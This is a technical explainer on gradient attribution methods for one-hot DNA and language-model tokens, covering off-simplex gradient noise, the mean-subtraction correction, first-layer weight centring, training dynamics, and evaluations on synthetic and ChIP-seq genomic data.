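# Off-manifold gradients in attribution for one-hot DNA and for language-model tokens

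## What does a gradient attribution measure on a DNA or text sequence?

Attribution methods score each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are letters (A, C, G and T) in a DNA sequence and tokens (words and pieces of words) in a text. Many popular methods start from the gradient, which consists of the partial derivatives of the output with respect to every number in the input. The gradient is quick to compute, since a single backward pass through the network yields scores for the whole sequence. But a derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change to the network's numerical input, while letters and tokens are discrete, so a position in a DNA sequence can hold an A or a C but nothing in between.

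In genomics, these networks are mostly sequence-to-function models, which take a stretch of DNA and predict what a laboratory assay would measure there, such as how accessible the DNA is to proteins or how active a nearby gene is. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) trained an early one, *Basset*, on 600-letter sequences to predict accessibility in 164 cell types. Current models are far larger. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, described in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva et al., 2026), takes a million letters and predicts 5,930 human genome tracks, each a series of measured values along the genome.

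Biologists use these models to estimate the effects of mutations and to design new regulatory sequences. They also want to know what the models have learned. The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) points out that good predictions alone reveal little about this. So researchers compute attribution scores after training and look for motifs, the short letter patterns that gene-regulating proteins bind.

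People who work with language models have a similar need, often for debugging. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the text of a film review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful attribution would give the rating the highest score. But methods can disagree badly. For the same model and review sentence, one common method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

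### From letters to numbers

The standard way to feed DNA to a network is one-hot encoding. Each position becomes a vector of four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. A sequence of length L therefore becomes an L × 4 array. The four columns are its channels. For the sequence GATA the array looks like this:

| Position | Letter | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
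| 1 | G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proteins need 20 channels, one for each amino acid. A language model would need one for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. In practice, its software skips the one-hot vector and looks up the token's row in a learned matrix $E$, which has one row per token. That row is the token embedding, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the rest of the network works only on embeddings.

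The lookup is still a multiplication in disguise. If $x$ is the one-hot vector of a token, then

$$e = xE$$

picks out exactly that token's row, because every other row gets multiplied by zero. A language model thus has the same kind of input as a DNA model, followed by one linear layer. The practical difference is where people take the gradient: at the one-hot array for DNA, and at the embeddings for text.

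### Scores from gradients

The oldest of these methods comes from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. Writing $f$ for the output and $x_{l,a}$ for the entry at position $l$ and channel $a$, the saliency map is

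$$G_{l,a} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{l,a}}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept only the largest across the colour channels, so their maps had no sign. In genomics, the usual saliency map keeps the sign and all four channels. For text, each token gets as many derivatives as its embedding has dimensions, and practitioners have to reduce these to one score. Bastings and colleagues list the mean, the mean absolute value and two vector norms as options in use.

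The output $f$ must be a single number. For a classifier, it can be the probability of one class or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. For a language model that generates text, it is typically the log-probability of a chosen token. Many genomic models predict a whole profile along the sequence, and Nagai and colleagues warn that how one reduces it to a single number can strongly affect the attributions.

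Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input and adds up the products at each position:

$$s_l = \sum_a x_{l,a}\, G_{l,a}.$$

For one-hot DNA, the gradient-times-input score at a position is the gradient in the channel of the base present, because the other channels are zero. For a token, the score is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at that embedding. The embedding lookup is linear, so by the chain rule the score is the same when computed at the token's one-hot vector.

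Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input clearly made a difference compared with $x = 0$. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

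$$\mathrm{IG}_{l,a} = (x_{l,a} - b_{l,a}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_{l,a}}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 1,000 steps. For text, the same formula applies to the embeddings, and summing over dimensions gives one score per token. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of information. All zeros is a common choice, and other options include a shuffled sequence or a [MASK] token (a placeholder for a hidden word). The scores depend on the choice of baseline.

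*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the input in one backward pass. Its scores also add up to the change in output from the reference, and they can be non-zero where the gradient is zero.

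Newer methods have not replaced these. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, a paper from March 2026, still includes the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG among its baselines on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta.

### Scores from running the model forward

One can also leave derivatives out of it, change the sequence and see what happens to the prediction. For DNA this is *in silico* mutagenesis (ISM). At each position one swaps the letter for each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and records

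$$\mathrm{ISM}(l, b) = f(x \text{ with letter } b \text{ at position } l) - f(x).$$

Kelley and colleagues drew the results as heat maps, with a column for each position and a row for each letter. For a region that is accessible in embryonic stem cells, the map showed that mutations in the binding motif of the protein complex AP-1, and in several letters around it, lowered the predicted accessibility.

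ISM is easy to interpret because it mirrors a real experiment in which biologists mutate every position of a sequence. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes it as the gold standard for scoring mutations computationally. But scanning a full sequence of length L takes 3L extra runs of the model, which would be three million for one AlphaGenome input. Avsec and colleagues ran ISM on short windows, in one case 20 letters around a mutation, and used a gradient score as an input to models that link genes with the distant DNA elements that regulate them.

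Trying the entire vocabulary at every position in a text, as one tries all three alternative bases in DNA, would be impractical, so methods differ in what they put in a token's place. Occlusion masks or replaces a token or a span of tokens and measures the change in an output such as the log-probability of a generated word. ReAgent substitutes plausible alternatives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates both alongside gradient × input on six language models. Some methods delete tokens. LIME, for instance, masks or drops random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results.

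Forward methods also have weaknesses. If two inputs each suffice to produce the output, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both look unimportant, as Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate with a small network. A sentence with a word removed may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about altered images, whose scores may drop only because the images are off-distribution. Agreement with a forward method is therefore useful evidence about an attribution, but it does not prove the attribution correct.

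### What a gradient predicts and what a mutation tests

For example, suppose a toy network counts how many of its four input letters match the pattern GATA and outputs the square of the count. It does this by adding four entries of the one-hot array (G at position 1, A at position 2, T at position 3 and A at position 4) and squaring the sum. On the sequence GATA, the sum is 4 and the output is 16.

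For the A at position 2, the derivative of the output with respect to the A entry is twice the sum, or 8, and the derivatives for C, G and T at that position are 0. The 8 means that raising the A entry from 1 to 1.01, with the other three left at 0, raises this model's output by about 0.08. However, the changed input doesn't represent any DNA sequence, because every entry in a one-hot encoding is either 0 or 1.

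A mutation from A to C lowers the A entry from 1 to 0 and raises the C entry from 0 to 1. The count falls to 3 and the output to 9, so ISM gives −7. The gradient can also estimate this change, as the derivative at the new letter minus the derivative at the old one, which is 0 − 8 = −8. The estimate is off by 1 because the model is nonlinear and changing a whole letter is a big step.

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) derived this difference rule for real models in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*. They tested it on a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 81 cell types. On 9,158 held-out sequences, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.7 with the true ISM values and were consistently closer to them than the raw gradient was. For sequences of 20,000 letters, the rule took roughly 1/8,000 of the time that ISM took.

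The toy model's other scores show how much the definition matters. Gradient × input gives every letter 8, for a total of 32, twice the model's output. IG from an all-zero baseline gives every letter 4, which adds up to the output of 16. All of these methods rank the four letters equally. But adding a constant to all four derivatives at a position changes the gradient × input score by that constant, while it cancels out in the difference rule.

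### Corners, mixtures and everything else

Whether such a constant matters depends on which numerical inputs correspond to something real. The geometry is easiest to picture with a three-letter alphabet, where each position is a point in three-dimensional space. The one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of a triangle called the simplex, which consists of all the points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1.

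The corners of the triangle are the real letters, and the rest of the triangle consists of mixtures. A point such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can be read as a set of frequencies, for example at a position where half of a group of related sequences have the first letter. Points off the triangle, such as (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) or (1.01, 0, 0), don't correspond to any mixture of letters.

DNA adds one dimension. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, write the four entries at a position as $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$, each between 0 and 1, with

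$$x + y + z + w = 1.$$

For DNA, the one-hot simplex is a tetrahedron in four-dimensional space, and a sequence of length $L$ is represented by one corner of a tetrahedron at each of its $L$ positions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the simplex has $V$ corners.

Training data lie only at the corners of the simplex, so the network was not trained even on mixtures. A line between two corners still connects two real sequences, and along it one entry falls by as much as another rises. ISM uses only the end points of such lines, so, as Majdandzic and colleagues note, the network's behavior off the simplex cannot affect it. That behavior can affect a gradient, which has four components at each position and can point in any direction in the four-dimensional space, including directions that leave the simplex and along which no data constrain the network. Which parts of a gradient carry information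 about real sequences, and how much do the other parts distort attribution scores for DNA and text?

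## Why can a gradient on one-hot DNA point away from every possible sequence?

The one-hot entries at a DNA position always sum to 1, so they can change in only three independent directions. The gradient can also have a component in a fourth direction, which changes the sum and so leads off the simplex. *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021) shows how to separate this component from the other three and proposes removing it from attribution scores.

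### Splitting the gradient

Replacing an A with a C changes the four entries (in the order A, C, G, T) by (−1, 1, 0, 0). Every movement within the simplex is a combination of such swaps, so its entries add up to zero. The vector

$$n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$$

is perpendicular to all of these movements, because its dot product with any vector is half the sum of that vector's entries. The factor of ½ gives it a length of 1. A step along $n$ raises all four channels equally, and no mutation does that.

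Let $G$ be the four derivatives at one position and $\mu$ their mean. The part of $G$ that points along $n$, the off-simplex component, is

$$(G \cdot n)\,n = \frac{\sum_a G_a}{2} \cdot \frac{(1,1,1,1)}{2} = \mu\,(1,1,1,1).$$

It has the same value in every channel, so removing it means subtracting the mean:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_a = G_a - \mu.$$

The gradient correction subtracts the mean derivative at each position from every derivative at that position. The formula holds for an alphabet of any size, so for a protein the mean is over 20 derivatives.

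Suppose that a sequence has an A at some position and that the gradient there is (2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8). The mean is 1.7.

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-simplex component | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Majdandzic and colleagues measure how far a gradient tilts away from the simplex with the formula

$$\sin \alpha = \frac{G \cdot n}{\lVert G \rVert}.$$

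Here the sine of the angle between the gradient and the simplex is 3.4 / 3.43, so the angle is about 82° and almost all of the gradient points off the simplex.

The correction lowers the gradient × input score of the A from 2.0 to 0.3. The most damaging of the three mutations, A to G, has an estimated effect of only 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6 both before and after the correction, even though the raw score makes the position look important.

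Gradient × input is affected by the off-simplex component because it implicitly compares the actual input with an all-zero input. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the score is a first-order estimate of the resulting change in output. Going from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) raises the sum of the entries from 0 to 1, so the comparison starts off the simplex.

One has to subtract the mean from the gradient before multiplying by the input. In the example, multiplying first gives (2.0, 0, 0, 0), whose mean is 0.5, and subtracting that mean gives the A a score of 1.5 instead of 0.3.

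### Same predictions, different gradients

More training data would not make the off-simplex component reliable. Take any model $f$ and any smooth function $h$, and define a second model that differs at one position $l$:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + h(x)\Big(\sum_a x_{l,a} - 1\Big).$$

On a real sequence the bracket is zero, so the two models make identical predictions. By the product rule, the derivatives of the second model are

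$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_{l,a}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{l,a}} + h(x) + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_{l,a}}\Big(\sum_{a'} x_{l,a'} - 1\Big).$$

The last term also vanishes on a real sequence, leaving the old gradient with $h(x)$ added to all four channels. The gradient at every other position is unchanged, because the only new term there is multiplied by the same bracket, which is zero.

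The two models have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out sequences, so no experiment on real sequences can distinguish them. One can add such a term at every position, each with its own $h$. Gradient × input uses only one channel per position, so a suitable choice of these functions can produce any gradient × input scores without changing any prediction. The corrected gradient is the same for all of these models, because adding $h$ to four numbers also adds $h$ to their mean.

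The earlier toy network, which counts matches to GATA and squares the count, is a small example of this. On the sequence GATA, its gradient at position 2 is (8, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting 8 times the bracket for that position leaves the output unchanged for all 256 four-letter sequences, but the gradient becomes (0, −8, −8, −8) and the gradient × input score of the A drops from 8 to 0. The corrected gradient is (6, −2, −2, −2) in both versions.

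Training data do constrain the network off the simplex when some positions are encoded as four zeros. Some pipelines encode unknown bases, written N in genome files, or the padding around a short sequence this way. At these positions the bracket is −1, so the extra term changes the prediction. (Encoding an N as 0.25 in each channel keeps it on the simplex and adds no such constraint.) But the all-zero vector is a single point some way from the letters, and the output there determines only the average slope between it and a letter, not the slope at the letter. For example, if $S$ is the sum of the four entries, the term $h\,S(S-1)$ is zero at both points but adds $h$ to each component of the gradient at the letter.

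Data don't fully determine the gradient in the directions that the correction keeps, either. Adding a multiple of $x_A x_C$ to the model's function, where $x_A$ and $x_C$ are the A and C entries at some position, changes no prediction for a real sequence, because a real position never has both letters. But it changes the C derivative when that position holds an A. So when Majdandzic and colleagues write that data support the component along the simplex, this can't mean that data determine it exactly. Data do constrain it more than the component along $n$, because both ends of every edge of the simplex are real sequences. The average slope along the edge from A to C must equal the difference between the two predictions, whereas a line along $n$ through a letter never reaches a second real sequence. Noise along the simplex can still survive the correction, and Majdandzic and colleagues warn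 that the correction does not address other sources of noise.

### The first layer

The proof shows that an off-simplex component can exist, but not why trained networks have one. Explaining that requires looking at the first layer, where the one-hot array enters the network.

In a convolutional network, the first layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide along the sequence. A filter that spans $K$ letters has weights $w_{k,a}$ for each filter position $k$ and channel $a$, plus a bias $b$. Over a given stretch of sequence it computes

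$$z = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_a w_{k,a}\, x_{k,a}.$$

Let $m_k$ be the mean of the four weights at filter position $k$. Subtracting $m_k$ from all four lowers $z$ by exactly $m_k$, whichever letter is present, because the entries sum to 1. Adding the same amount to the bias restores the original value:

$$z = \Big(b + \sum_k m_k\Big) + \sum_k \sum_a (w_{k,a} - m_k)\, x_{k,a}.$$

After this centring, every filter gives the same value as before on every real sequence, and so does the rest of the network.

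Centring does, however, change the gradient. By the chain rule, the four derivatives at a sequence position are weighted sums of the filter weights applied there, with the same coefficients before and after centring. Centring makes the four weights at each filter position average zero, so the four derivatives also average zero. The ordinary gradient of the centred network therefore equals the corrected gradient of the original network, provided that the one-hot array enters only through this layer. In the GATA toy, centring changes the weights at position 2 from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and raises the bias from 0 to 1.

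With all-zero padding, the equivalence is only approximate. When a filter extends past the end of the sequence, its weights contribute nothing at the padded positions, but it still adds the full enlarged bias, so the predictions can shift.

This recipe is older than the gradient correction. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early description of DeepLIFT, recommended it in a passage on "weight normalization for constrained inputs", with one-hot encoding as the example. For any group of inputs with a constant sum $c$, the paper subtracts the mean weight $\mu$ from each weight and adds $c\mu$ to the bias. It does this because DeepLIFT's multipliers (the factors that turn a change in an input into a contribution) equal the weights in a linear layer, so an arbitrary mean would systematically inflate or deflate the contributions from some filter columns relative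 to others.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the centred layer on a network that had to recognise 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. Centring also made the all-zero reference meaningful, because a first-layer filter's value on an all-zero input is its bias, and after centring that bias equals the filter's average value over the four bases at each position. With this reference, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. They did not report scores without centring, so the experiment does not show how much centring contributed.

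### Why training leaves it there

The filter weights start as random numbers, so the four at a given filter position generally don't average to zero. If each is an independent draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean has standard deviation $\sigma/2$. On average, a quarter of the weight vector's squared length lies along $n$, because $n$ is one direction out of four.

Gradient descent does little about this. Write $\delta_i$ for the derivative of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a filter's value at place $i$ in the training sequences. The derivative with respect to a weight adds up $\delta_i$ over the places where the corresponding letter is present:

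$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{k,a}} = \sum_i \delta_i\, x_{i,k,a}.$$

Now sum over the four channels. Exactly one letter is present at each place, so

$$\sum_a \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{k,a}} = \sum_i \delta_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so at every step of plain gradient descent, the sum of the four weights at each filter position changes by the same amount as the bias. Training changes the contrasts between letters, but the differences between these sums stay as they were at initialisation. If the sums at two filter positions differ by 0.3 when training starts, they still differ by 0.3 when it ends.

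Many networks apply batch normalisation, which subtracts each filter's average value over a batch of training data. Shifting the bias then has no effect, so the bias has zero gradient, and plain gradient descent leaves the channel sums at their initial values (again ignoring padded ends).

This is a case of a more general rule. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that if adding the same constant to every parameter in a group doesn't change the loss, the sum of those parameters stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their example is at the network's output, where adding the same constant to every class's score leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) cautions that the general link between symmetries and conserved quantities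 is more nuanced than earlier frameworks suggest. The one-hot case doesn't depend on that general link because it follows directly from the sum above, and it also holds for steps of finite size.

If the off-simplex component of the gradient comes from the initial weights, larger initial weights should make it larger. Majdandzic and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on both synthetic and real data.

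Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can remove the differences. According to Kunin and colleagues, the otherwise constant sum then shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Their measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier, matched the formula almost perfectly over 100 passes through the training data. But weak decay may barely shrink the differences. Majdandzic and colleagues trained on their synthetic data for about 14,000 steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.001 and a weight-decay penalty of strength 0.000001. Under plain gradient descent, those settings would shrink the differences by less than 0.01%.

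In fact they trained with Adam, an optimizer for which the sum rule fails. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this makes all updates equally large. Suppose the loss gradients for the four weights are (3, −1, −1, −1). They add to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the sum of the weights unchanged. Adam lowers the first weight by the learning rate and raises each of the other three by the same amount, so the sum grows by twice the learning rate. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports a similar failure for a different symmetry. For two-layer linear networks under a continuous-time version of Adam, the paper found a conserved quantity only in the trivial case where every layer has a single unit.

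Adam can thus enlarge the off-simplex component as well as shrink it, and the loss does not correct this, because differences between channel sums have no effect on predictions. The usual description of the component as "random noise" is therefore not quite accurate for networks trained this way. Part of it is left over from the random initialization, and part has built up from the same gradients through which the network learned its motifs, so the component may be correlated with those motifs.

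### Anders and colleagues' general theorem

The non-identifiability proof applies whenever the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, not just to DNA. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved a version for curved surfaces a year before the gradient correction appeared. It focused on deliberate manipulation, in which a company hides what its model relies on.

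The simplest case in the paper is a linear model on data that satisfy a linear equation $\hat w \cdot x = b$. Adding $\lambda(\hat w \cdot x - b)$ to the model changes no prediction on these data but adds $\lambda \hat w$ to the gradient. With $\hat w = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $b = 1$, this is the one-hot construction with a constant $h$.

They illustrate it with a bank whose model gives an applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times that expression to the model changes no lending decision, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. In an attribution, the model now appears to depend almost exclusively on income and taxes.

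For the general theorem, suppose that the data fill a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional input space. In coordinates whose first $d$ directions run along the surface, one can extend any smooth function $f$ on the surface to a function $F$ on the whole space such that, at every point of the surface,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} \partial f / \partial x_i & \text{if } i \le d, \\ v_i & \text{if } i > d, \end{cases}$$

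where one may choose the $v_i$ freely. It follows that for any classifier and any target attribution map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the data and whose gradient matches the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ (once one has scaled all scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5).

For images, $d/D$ is small. Anders and colleagues treated 784-pixel images as locally 30-dimensional, which gives a bound of about 0.04. For one-hot DNA, three of the four directions at each position lie along the simplex, so $d/D$ is 3/4 and the bound is weak. A manipulator cannot forge a full four-channel saliency map for DNA, because the differences between channels are fixed. Gradient × input can still be forged, because the one free number per position is enough to set its score.

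Anders and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks by fine-tuning copies of three image classifiers to keep the originals' outputs but produce attribution maps shaped like the number 42. The resulting maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a similarity index where 1 means identical. The copies behaved almost the same as the originals, but not identically as in the theorem. When the researchers manipulated the plain gradient, accuracy fell from 94.72% to 94.58% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and from 92.47% to 91.77% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

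Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the directions that run along the data surface:

$$\hat h(x) = P\, \nabla g(x),$$

where $g$ is the classifier and $P$ the projection. After projection, the original and manipulated networks gave similar maps. The maps were also less noisy, which Anders and colleagues put down to training leaving the perpendicular components essentially random. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations (2022)* describes the same pattern on five image datasets, where the components along the estimated surface looked meaningful and the perpendicular ones resembled random noise, though this was a visual judgment.

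The difficulty with images is that nobody knows the surface. Anders and colleagues had to estimate it, from each picture's nearest neighbours or with a second neural network, and for CIFAR10 this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. For one-hot DNA, the definition of the encoding supplies the surface. The projection at each position is

$$P = I - n\,n^{\mathsf T},$$

with $I$ the identity matrix, and applying it means subtracting the mean.

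### Who found it first?

Majdandzic and colleagues overstate their case when they call off-simplex noise a "previously overlooked" source of error, and they do not cite two relevant earlier papers. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues published the equivalent operation on the weights, for one-hot DNA, as a fix for distorted importance scores. By 2020, Anders and colleagues had explained why gradients perpendicular to the data are unreliable and proposed projecting them out, though they did not discuss one-hot inputs and left applications to language for future work.

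Majdandzic and Koo connected the two in 2021. They identified the surface as the one-hot simplex and corrected the gradient directly, which works on a trained model without changing its weights. They also tested the correction on synthetic DNA sequences with known motifs, which neither earlier paper had done.

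## How large is the effect in genomic models, and how much does the correction help?

The off-simplex component matters in practice only if it is large enough to change which letters look important. Majdandzic and Koo tested this in 2021 on synthetic DNA, planting motifs in every sequence so that they knew which letters mattered. In 2023, Majdandzic and colleagues repeated the test with more attribution methods and added networks trained on real data. In both papers, the correction brought attribution maps closer to the planted motifs. But the gain seems modest, and one of the three measures would have improved whether or not the removed component was noise.

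### The planted-motif test

The synthetic dataset contains 20,000 random sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contain three to five "core" motifs, drawn from the binding motifs of five proteins. Negative sequences contain motifs drawn from a pool of the core motifs and 100 others. A network that has to tell the two classes apart should therefore rely on the core motifs.

Majdandzic and Koo trained four convolutional networks on this task, each 50 times from different random initial weights. The design of the two shallow networks encourages each first-layer filter to learn a whole motif, while the two deep ones tend to build motifs up over several layers. One network of each depth applied ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the first layer's output, and the other applied an exponential.

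The 2021 paper examined saliency maps and IG. The 2023 paper added SmoothGrad and expected gradients. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of 25 copies of a sequence, each with random noise added to every entry. Expected gradients, as used in that paper, averages IG over 10 baselines, each a shuffled version of the sequence.

Both papers scored the maps before and after the correction in three ways:

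- Cosine similarity compares all four channels with a ground-truth array. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
- AUROC uses only the gradient × input scores. It is the probability that a random motif position scores higher than a random background position, so guessing gives 0.5.
- AUPR uses the same scores. It summarises what share of the top-scoring positions belong to motifs as one lowers the cut-off to take in more of them.

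All three measures improved consistently across the four networks, but the size of the improvement is less clear. In 2021, Majdandzic and Koo called it "small, but significant" in their abstract and "quite modest, though very consistent" in the text. They reported no statistical test, writing that "improvements are visually discernable, thus the improvement is significant". The abstract of a 2022 preprint by Majdandzic and Koo dropped "small", and by 2023 the description had changed to "substantial".

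The 2021 and 2023 papers used the same synthetic task, the same four networks and the same number of runs, and the later paper doesn't explain the stronger wording. Both papers show the gains as scatter plots, with one point per training run, and neither gives an average gain in its main text. The 2021 description better fits what they report about the gradients themselves.

### How far do the gradients tilt?

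Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at every position and counted how many positions exceeded each of three thresholds. The table shows their counts for the synthetic task and two figures calculated from geometry. The first is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the simplex when the angle equals the threshold. The second is the probability that a uniformly random direction in four dimensions exceeds the threshold on either side of the simplex. For a threshold $\theta$ in radians, this probability is $1 - (2\theta + \sin 2\theta)/\pi$.

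| Angle to the simplex | Share of squared length off the simplex | Positions in trained networks | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30° | Over 25% | 20–40% | 39% |
| Over 45° | Over 50% | 10–20% | 18% |
| Over 60° | Over 75% | 5–15% | 6% |

Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar counts.

The angles between the gradients and the simplex cluster around zero, and both papers conclude that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex. But even a random vector is mostly aligned with it, because three of the four directions at each position lie along the simplex. The angles of random vectors have a standard deviation of about 32°. At motif positions, Majdandzic and Koo found a standard deviation of about 25° for the shallow exponential network and very similar results for the others, which is only somewhat narrower than chance. Angles over 60° are nevertheless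 up to about two and a half times as common in the trained networks as among random vectors.

The angles spread more widely at background positions than at motif positions. Majdandzic and Koo take this as a sign that the background is more prone to off-simplex noise, but the same amount of noise at both kinds of position would be enough to produce this pattern. If the off-simplex component has length 1 and the rest of the gradient has length 3, as it might inside a motif, the angle is 18°. In the background, where the letters make little difference to the prediction and the rest of the gradient might have length 0.5, the angle is 63°.

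A large angle doesn't have to mean an error, either. The toy network that counts matches to GATA contains no noise, yet its gradient at position 2 is (8, 0, 0, 0), which gives an angle of exactly 30°. The angle is at least 30° whenever all four derivatives at a position have the same sign. Majdandzic and colleagues call the noise "pervasive" in their abstract, but the counts show only that tilted gradients are common. The comparison with the planted motifs is needed to tell whether the tilt harms attribution.

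### Which of the metrics could have failed?

For cosine similarity, the ground truth at each position starts as four probabilities, one per letter. These are the planted motif's letter frequencies, or 0.25 each in the background. Majdandzic and colleagues subtract 0.25 from each probability, so the background values become zero and the four values at every position add up to zero.

This makes an improvement almost inevitable. Write $T$ for the ground truth and $G$ for the gradient. Their cosine similarity is

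$$\cos(G, T) = \frac{G \cdot T}{\lVert G \rVert\, \lVert T \rVert}.$$

The off-simplex component is the same number $\mu$ in all four channels, so it contributes $\mu \sum_a T_a = 0$ to the numerator of the cosine similarity. Removing it reduces $\lVert G \rVert$ without changing the numerator, so any nonzero cosine similarity moves further from zero.

In the earlier example, the gradient is (2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8). If the motif requires an A at this position, the ground truth is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the correction raises the cosine similarity from 0.10 to 0.77. If the motif requires a G instead, it goes from −0.10 to −0.77. The correction amplifies whatever agreement or disagreement was already there. Even if the mean gradient identified every motif position perfectly, removing it would still raise a positive cosine similarity.

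The same algebra explains a plot that Majdandzic and Koo offer in support of their hypothesis. It shows that motif positions with larger angles gain more cosine similarity. If $c$ is the cosine similarity after the correction and $\alpha$ is the angle, the similarity before it was $c \cos\alpha$, so the gain is

$$c\,(1 - \cos\alpha).$$

Larger angles give larger gains for any positive $c$, so that trend is not evidence of noise. However, most of the points with large angles lie close to the maximum gain, $1 - \cos\alpha$, which shows that $c$ is close to 1 there and the part of the gradient along the simplex points in nearly the right direction. The formula also explains why the average gain is modest, since the cosine similarity at a position can rise by at most 0.09 at 25°, compared with 0.5 at 60°.

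There is no such guarantee for AUROC and AUPR. They depend only on the score of the letter present, which the correction lowers by $\mu$ at each position. Subtracting the same $\mu$ everywhere would not change the ranking of positions, but if $\mu$ were higher at motif positions, the correction could make the ranking worse. This could realistically happen because the updates that teach the network its motifs can also build up some of the off-simplex component.

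Suppose the noise-free gradient is (8, 0, 0, 0) at a motif letter and zero in the background, and all four channels at every position carry independent noise of equal size. The correction lowers the motif letter's average score by 25%, from 8 to 6, but lowers the standard deviation of the noise by only 13%, so motif letters become harder to tell from the background and AUROC falls.

It rose in the trained networks, and so did AUPR. This is the best evidence in the two papers that the correction works as proposed, because both scores could have fallen instead. The increase implies that, in these networks, the off-simplex component blurs the difference between motif and background more than it sharpens it. The planted motifs only approximate what a network uses, because it may ignore some of them and the random background can match a core motif by chance. Majdandzic and Koo attribute a group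 of false positives that the correction did not remove to such matches.

### Real genomic data

Nobody knows the true importance of each letter in real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues built a substitute ground truth for each of ten ChIP-seq datasets, which record where particular proteins bind in the genome of a human cell line. For each of their network designs, they trained 50 networks with different initial weights and slightly different numbers of filters, and averaged the 50 saliency maps. They then measured how much closer the correction brought an individual network's map to this average, and found that it came closer at positions with large angles.

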